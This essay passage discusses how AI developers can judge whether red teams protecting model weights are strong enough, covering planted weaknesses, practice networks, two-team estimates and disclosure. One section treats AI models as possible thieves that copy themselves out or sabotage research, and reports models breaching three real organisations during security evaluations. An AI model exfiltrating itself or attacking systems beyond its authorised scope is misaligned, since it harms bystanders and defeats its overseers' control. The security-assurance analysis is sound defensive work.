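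Version 0.1 is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. The weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no internet connection. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and only approved code can run inside.

The draft has no requirement of its own for red-teaming or penetration testing. Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that companies need to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and they expect companies to apply most of the existing government controls as well. Later versions may therefore fill the gap. But a team able to imitate a top-priority state operation also takes years to assemble, so there is a reasonable case for including that requirement in the first version too.

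The closest the draft comes to a red-team requirement is a control from the NIST catalogue under which companies conduct "exfiltration tests", meaning attempts to get protected data out. Each company decides how often to run them, with no minimum, and the draft doesn't specify who should do the work, so a company could use its own staff every few years.

The requirements for equipment are much tighter. Encryption devices on the links between sites must be validated to at least the third of four levels in a US government standard. Companies must also install two devices from different suppliers, one after the other, in case one has a hidden flaw. The people who check whether the whole arrangement works face no similar requirements.

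### Defences that need less skill to test

The limit on outgoing data makes finding good testers less of a problem, because an engineer can check much of the limit by measurement. RAND gives an example in which a server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, a thief would need about 285 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at least ten times smaller than its file. At a tenth of the size, copying would still take about 28 years.

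Anyone competent can test whether the limit holds by trying to send more than it allows. The test does not require intelligence agency experience, and the result means the same whichever firm does it.

An attacker would then look for a way around the limit, so skill matters again. Under the draft, large transfers between enclaves go on encrypted drives, so a thief might go after the drives and their keys. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that the limit only works if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Somebody has to look for cases where these assumptions fail, and a team that has seen only ordinary company networks may not think of them.

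### Letting testers in

An SL5 site would be hard to test in the usual way. Under the draft, only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting can enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers, has an escort who logs what they do. Escorted testers couldn't find out whether anyone would notice an intruder, because their escort would be watching them.

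Their software has a similar problem, because code must be tested and digitally signed before it can run in an enclave. A red team would have to submit its attack tools for approval first, which is a stricter form of the CHECK rule that testers explain their tools to the customer. A company could make an exception, but it would then be testing a slightly different system from the one it relies on.

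The company could instead vet the testers as if they were its own senior staff. The draft already does something like this for outside hardware developers, who get one of the five levels. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the most capable states, and list this among their main open questions. A foreign agency would have a strong reason to recruit testers who had just worked out how to steal the weights.

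A lab that wanted CHECK testers to attack an SL5 site might therefore find their government security clearance more useful than their exam certificates.

### Who checks the checkers

For secure buildings, the draft borrows the specifications that US agencies use for rooms where people handle intelligence secrets. A government official normally approves such a room, but under the draft the company's chief security officer or the site manager does. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

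The same doubt applies to red teams. A developer that chooses the testers, sets the scope and decides which results to publish is close to certifying itself, even if the testers are independent and highly skilled.

The people who understand these defences best also tend to sell services to the labs. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report on model weights, runs Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The SL5 draft acknowledges two of his colleagues. CREST has a similar overlap with the companies it accredits. There are so few specialists that it would be hard to write a credible standard without them, but a standard that called for a particular kind of testing would also create customers for the companies that sell it.

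Governments could supply testers who don't have this conflict. RAND thinks reaching SL5 will probably take help from the national security community, and the draft mentions several forms of help, including classified contracts, shared intelligence and encryption devices that only government contractors can buy. It doesn't propose that government red teams attack the labs.

### When a model test reaches a real company

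Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models among the possible thieves, since a model might try to copy itself out or sabotage research. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The rules on scope and consent that bind accredited penetration testers probably didn't cover these evaluations, because they tested a model and no customer had ordered an attack on a network. An accredited firm that ran such an evaluation might still be bound by its code of conduct, but CHECK and CREST didn't write their rules for cases where the model being tested picks the target. Even if the rules had applied, they might not have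 prevented the breaches, since a person can agree a scope correctly and still connect the test to the wrong network.

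## What else could show that a test team is strong enough?

RAND recommends an elite outside team for developers that want to withstand organised criminals, but doesn't explain how a developer should recognise one. A developer could examine a team's past work, watch the team attack a practice network, or hide weaknesses in its own systems and count how many the team finds. It could also hire a second team, or ask a government for help. All of these cost more than checking a certificate, and a firm or developer that wants a flattering result can manipulate most of them.

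### Past work

The European Central Bank gives banks a list of questions for red-team firms. The most useful ones are hard to answer well without evidence:

- Has the firm imitated the most advanced attackers, and can it give examples and references?
- Can it demonstrate exploits or vulnerabilities that it found in similar environments?
- Which named people will do the work, and what will each of them do?
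- Has the test manager run, or helped to run, an intelligence-led red-team test before?
- Has the firm published research or vulnerabilities, or won awards?
- Does it have its own tools, and its own ways of getting past particular security products?

A bank can send the questions out as a self-assessment form, but a firm can answer yes to nearly all of them. One question is whether the firm does enough research "to identify all significant vulnerabilities", and no honest firm could say yes to that. An interview works better because the buyer can pick a vulnerability that a named tester discovered and ask how they found it, what they tried first and how long it took. A tester who is claiming a colleague's discovery will soon run out of details. The buyer needs a few days of an experienced engineer's time to judge the answers.

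Firms choose their own references, so they offer satisfied customers, and some customers are satisfied because the testers found little. A buyer can reduce this problem by asking for references from the firm's five most recent red-team tests. It can also ask each customer whether the testers the firm is now offering did the work.

Published vulnerabilities are harder to fake, but a firm can still inflate its count with trivial flaws in obscure programs. The severity of the flaws and the number of people who use the software therefore matter more than the total.

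There is a little evidence that a tester's record of past discoveries predicts performance. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's live computer science network for about ten hours. The researchers scored each finding for severity and technical difficulty, and published each person's certificates and past discoveries. The four who had found serious flaws in software with at least 500,000 users averaged 78 points, while the other six averaged 50. The people who listed an OSCP certificate included those who came fourth, fifth, ninth and last.

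Ten people are far too few to settle the matter, and the scoring was designed to favour technically difficult findings, which suits researchers. Lin and colleagues defend certificates as a sign of competence, citing surveys of employers and salaries. Those surveys show that employers value certificates, but the scores are more direct evidence of what certificate holders can do.

A public record can also underrate people. One of the ten had found many flaws for clients but couldn't give details because of confidentiality agreements. Somebody who spent ten years breaking into networks for an intelligence agency might have no public record.

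### Trials on a practice network

A buyer who doesn't trust a firm's account of its past can watch the firm work. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for 52 people in 12 teams, nine of them from security companies. Each team attacked its own copy of a fictional company's network, which had 13 servers and a simulated industrial plant. The teams tried to create a new administrator account on the office network and to make the simulated plant release toxic chemicals.

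Each alert a team set off added points to its penalty, and the team with the lowest penalty won. The number of points depended on the alert's severity and the monitoring program that raised it. A critical alert from the program Suricata added 500 points, while a low-severity one added 10.

Eight teams achieved the office objective. Only one achieved the plant objective, and it ranked last for stealth on the office network. A buyer should therefore see separate results for objectives and stealth, because a combined score would hide the difference between a team that gets far and one that stays undetected. Six of the nine company teams and two of the three academic teams achieved the office objective, the same proportion, so working for a security company did not predict success, at least on that day.

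Kern and colleagues compared the teams' attacks with a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-backed group. The teams used all 28 of the advisory's techniques that could be used on the practice network. The researchers treat this as a sign that the competition was realistic. It is also a reason not to grade teams by their list of techniques, since ordinary professionals used every applicable technique attributed to a state-backed group.

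Scores varied similarly in the trial on the university network. The best person scored 111 points and the worst 25, yet all ten found at least one critical vulnerability, so a pass mark of one such finding would not have distinguished them. The time people spent actively working didn't predict their success. The strongest testers checked their scanners' output carefully by hand, while weaker testers trusted it and missed opportunities.

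Neither trial was hard enough to identify a state-grade team. The organisers of StealthCup switched off the software that would have blocked attacks, showed teams almost immediately which alerts they had triggered, and let them start again after mistakes. They didn't require teams to use unpublished flaws, because they thought few people would enter if they had to use up something so valuable. At the university, the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have stopped.

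Detection is also hard to score. Competitions have counted the risk of detection since at least 2010, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), and CREST counts it in its three-hour red-team practical. But monitoring programs raise false alarms. For two of the three StealthCup teams whose alerts the researchers checked, more than 90% of the alerts from one program had nothing to do with an attack. The organisers gave that program's minor alerts very little weight, but a ranking based on such alerts still partly reflects how well the weights were chosen.

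Rankings may not carry over to other conditions either. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark for software that defends simulated networks. One defender scored about −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −843 against a different one. Test teams' rankings could change in the same way between a network with ordinary monitoring and one with expert defenders.

A trial for state-grade teams would need several weeks, human defenders and a network without easy ways in. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for professional testers, three people working for four weeks would cost about $29,000, so ten teams would cost about $290,000. These figures exclude the defenders, the network and the higher rates that firms charge for their best people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has some of the expertise. It has built a simulated corporate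 network whose full takeover takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI uses the network to test AI models, but human teams could attack it too.

A firm can game a trial by entering its best people and then sending others to the customer, so results should be recorded for named individuals. Teams can also learn the network over repeated attempts. StealthCup's organisers changed the usernames and passwords whenever a team started again, but kept the same routes through the network to keep the contest fair. A permanent trial would need new routes every year, and designing them would probably be its largest running cost.

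### Weaknesses planted in the real target

A developer can also measure a team during the real test by planting weaknesses in its own systems and counting how many the team finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) lists this as one way to learn how often a company's testers find flaws. The count helps a reader interpret a clean report by indicating what the team would probably have missed.

The weaknesses need to differ in difficulty. Lin and colleagues rated how hard each finding was to detect on a scale from 1 to 10, and a developer could use the same scale. The examples in the table are new.

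| Score | What it takes to find the weakness | What an AI developer could plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A vulnerability scanner | A test server without the latest updates |
| 4 | Public hacking tools or careful manual work | An internal web form that passes commands to a database |
| 6 | A simple custom script, or a combination with another weakness | A login in a shared folder that opens a second system |
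| 8 | A complex custom script, or a chain of several weaknesses | A subtle flaw in the company's own program for loading model weights |
| 10 | The resources of a state | Nothing that most companies could create |

Planting matters most at the upper levels. The ten professionals at the university submitted 69 valid findings, including duplicates, and only one finding scored above 4 for difficulty of detection, with a 6. A test on an ordinary network can therefore end without any evidence about how the team handles harder problems.

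Suppose a developer plants five weaknesses at level 8, and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a real path of similar difficulty leads to the weights. The test team finds no real path. If it found four of the five planted weaknesses, the outsider could assume that it finds about 80% of paths of that difficulty, and the chance that a real path exists would fall to about 17%. If it found just one, the chance would fall only to about 44%.

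Five is a small number, though. A team that finds 55% of such weaknesses on average would still find all five about one time in 20. With ten planted weaknesses, a team that finds 74% on average would find all ten about as often.

A red team may also miss a planted weakness because it took a different route. The developer can check whether this happened by giving the team hints afterwards. Lin and colleagues did this with an AI agent, giving it hints at five levels of detail for four vulnerabilities it had missed. The agent found all four at some level of hint, which suggests that it had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them. A human team that succeeds after a small hint probably has the skill and needed more time, while a team that fails with every hint lacks it.

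A developer that wants its clean report to look impressive has a reason to plant easy weaknesses and call them hard. Its staff could also tip off the testers, or the testers might recognise a planted flaw because the file was changed recently. An independent person should choose and grade the weaknesses, and give the list to a third party before the test starts. The StealthCup organisers had outside specialists review their planned attack routes, then tested every technique themselves to check that it worked.

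The main danger of planting weaknesses is that a criminal or spy could find one before the testers do. Each weakness should therefore lead to a decoy file instead of the model weights, and someone should monitor it constantly and remove it when the test ends. Planting weaknesses in a copy of the system avoids this danger, but a copy lacks the staff and the years of forgotten changes that attackers exploit in a real network.

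### Two teams on one target

Planted weaknesses measure how well a team finds the kinds of weakness that somebody has already thought of. A second team testing the same system will have its own ideas about where to look, and comparing the two reports gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both teams missed.

Biologists use the same method to count fish, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If many fish in the second catch have tags, the population is probably small.

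Suppose team A finds 20 attack paths and team B finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 paths, or half. If B also found half of all the paths that exist, its 15 paths are half of the total, so the total is 30. The general formula is:

total = (A's paths × B's paths) ÷ shared paths = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

On this estimate, A found two thirds of the paths and B found half. Together they found 25 different paths, so about five remain. The calculation, which *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out for two inspectors, needs only the numbers of paths found by A alone, by B alone and by both. A developer could publish those numbers (10, 5 and 10) without describing any of the paths.

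The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With eight shared paths the total would be 37.5, and with 12 it would be 25. When the overlap is very small, the estimate is too unreliable to use. At the university, all ten people together found 49 vulnerabilities. The two highest scorers had 13 and 8 findings and, judging by the titles, shared only one, a server-management system that still had its factory password. The formula gives a total of 104 from those figures, but a second shared finding would have halved it to 52.

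A developer could cheat when deciding what counts as the same path. Two paths might share their first three steps and then diverge. Counting them as one increases the overlap, which lowers the estimated total and makes the testing look more complete.

The method also assumes that B is no more likely to find a path that A found than one that A missed. But real teams tend to find the same easy paths. If a system has 20 easy paths that each team finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones that each team finds 10% of the time, then on average each team finds 22 paths and they share 16.6. The formula would estimate a total of about 29 paths, less than half of the actual 60.

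The method cannot count paths that neither team could ever find, just as a biologist using it cannot count fish small enough to swim through both nets. Suppose the network in the first example has 30 more paths, all through unpublished flaws that neither team knows how to look for. A still finds 20 paths, B still finds 15, and they still have 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. It would also be 30 if there were 300 extra paths.

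Several scanners or several human testers can all miss the same problem. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports a test of nine scanners on 194 passwords, keys and other credentials exposed in web applications. All nine missed the same 27, which only manual analysis found. Six of the ten professionals at the university found a vulnerability in a server-management system, but none of them found the same vulnerability in an older system whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open the page. The AI agent found it there because it worked from the command line and could ignore the browser's warning.

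More sophisticated statistics have the same limit. *STADS* (2018) uses methods from ecology to estimate the chance that automated software testing has missed an error, but its guarantee covers only errors the testing tool could detect. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that modern software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. If he is right, estimating the total number of paths that run through software flaws makes little sense, and the estimate of 30 describes only what teams like these two can find.

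A small overlap between two teams' findings is more informative than a large one. If the teams searched the same systems and found mostly different things, both missed a lot. A large overlap may mean that there are few paths left to find, or just that the teams are very similar. A developer gets the most from a second team with a different background, such as vulnerability researchers following a team of Windows specialists.

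The teams must also attack the same system. If the developer fixes everything A finds before B arrives, B can't find the same paths. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes leaving the flaws in place for the second team, and warns that the estimate loses value when developers change the code quickly. Few AI developers would leave known routes to their weights open for months, so the two teams would have to work at the same time without talking to each other. Two teams at the EU minimum would take 72 person-weeks in total.

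### Help from a government

States have abilities that no commercial team can practise, so a government could supply what the other methods can't. Governments already test AI models for developers. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its US counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers. These arrangements cover what the models can do rather than lab security, but they give both sides some practice in working together.

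A government could lend a serving operator to a commercial team. The operator would know how state hackers work today and could judge which defences would slow down their colleagues. The agency would lose a scarce specialist for the length of the test. It would probably also forbid the use of software flaws it hasn't published, because the developer would see them and want them fixed. A developer could exaggerate the help by announcing that government hackers took part when one person had joined for a week.

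It would be easier for an agency to brief the testers on how a particular state has approached AI companies, much as the Pentagon does for its own red teams. The testers would then choose more realistic attack routes, but the briefing wouldn't give them the skill to follow those routes. The agency would also have to trust everyone it briefed.

The strongest evidence would come from a classified test, in which an agency's own team attacks the developer with its own tools and publishes a summary. Outsiders would have to trust the agency, which might keep quiet about a flaw it wanted to use elsewhere. A government that wants its country's AI companies to look secure might also make the summary sound better than the results. Agreeing on the summary's headings before the test, and publishing it whatever the result, would reduce both problems. The NSA scores military red teams in secret, but AISI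 has shown that a government body can publish useful results without revealing its methods. For example, AISI reported that one AI model succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks.

Any strong test carries risk, whoever runs it. Hurel and colleagues list the dangers of letting outsiders evaluate a model, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Network testers pose the same dangers, and their report may describe a working route to the weights. The researchers' advice to give outsiders as little access as they need, for a limited time, applies here too. But testers who can only use a narrow account for a few days learn less, so the developer has to decide how much risk to accept for a better test.

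### A model disclosure

A developer that has used some of these methods still has to tell outsiders what they showed. Lin and colleagues set a good example in their study of the university network. They say that their participants had ten hours, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks, that the IT staff knew about the test, and that ten people were too few for statistical conclusions. Readers can discount the results accordingly. Developers have said much less about tests of their own networks.

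The table shows what an invented developer could publish.

| Item | Disclosure | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six testers, two of whom have published serious flaws in widely used software | At least two of them can find new flaws |
| Weeks | 16 weeks full time, or 96 person-weeks | Over half the effort of ten criminals working for four months, but under 2% of a full-size OC4 operation |
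| Starting access | An employee's laptop and login, and design documents from week 8 | Nobody tested the outer defences |
| Exclusions | Break-ins, bribery and the cloud provider's own systems | These routes remain untested |
| Tools withheld | No unpublished flaws in other companies' software | An attacker who has such flaws might get further |
| Planted weaknesses | Found 6 of 6 at level 4, 3 of 4 at level 6 and 1 of 4 at level 8 | The team may well have missed hard paths |
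| Result | Did not reach the weights. Staff noticed the team in week 5. | An intruder had about a month before anyone reacted |
| Strongest attacker the result speaks to | A criminal group at OC3 with an employee's login | The test is little evidence about states |

The testers should write the last line, because the developer has an interest in naming a stronger attacker. They should also sign and date the whole disclosure, since a network can change a lot in a few months.

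The exclusions could help a thief by showing what the team didn't test. A developer could publish them in general terms, as in the table, and give the exact list to an auditor or a government body. If it prefers not to publish even the general terms, it should say that it has withheld some exclusions, so that readers don't assume the team was allowed to attack everything.
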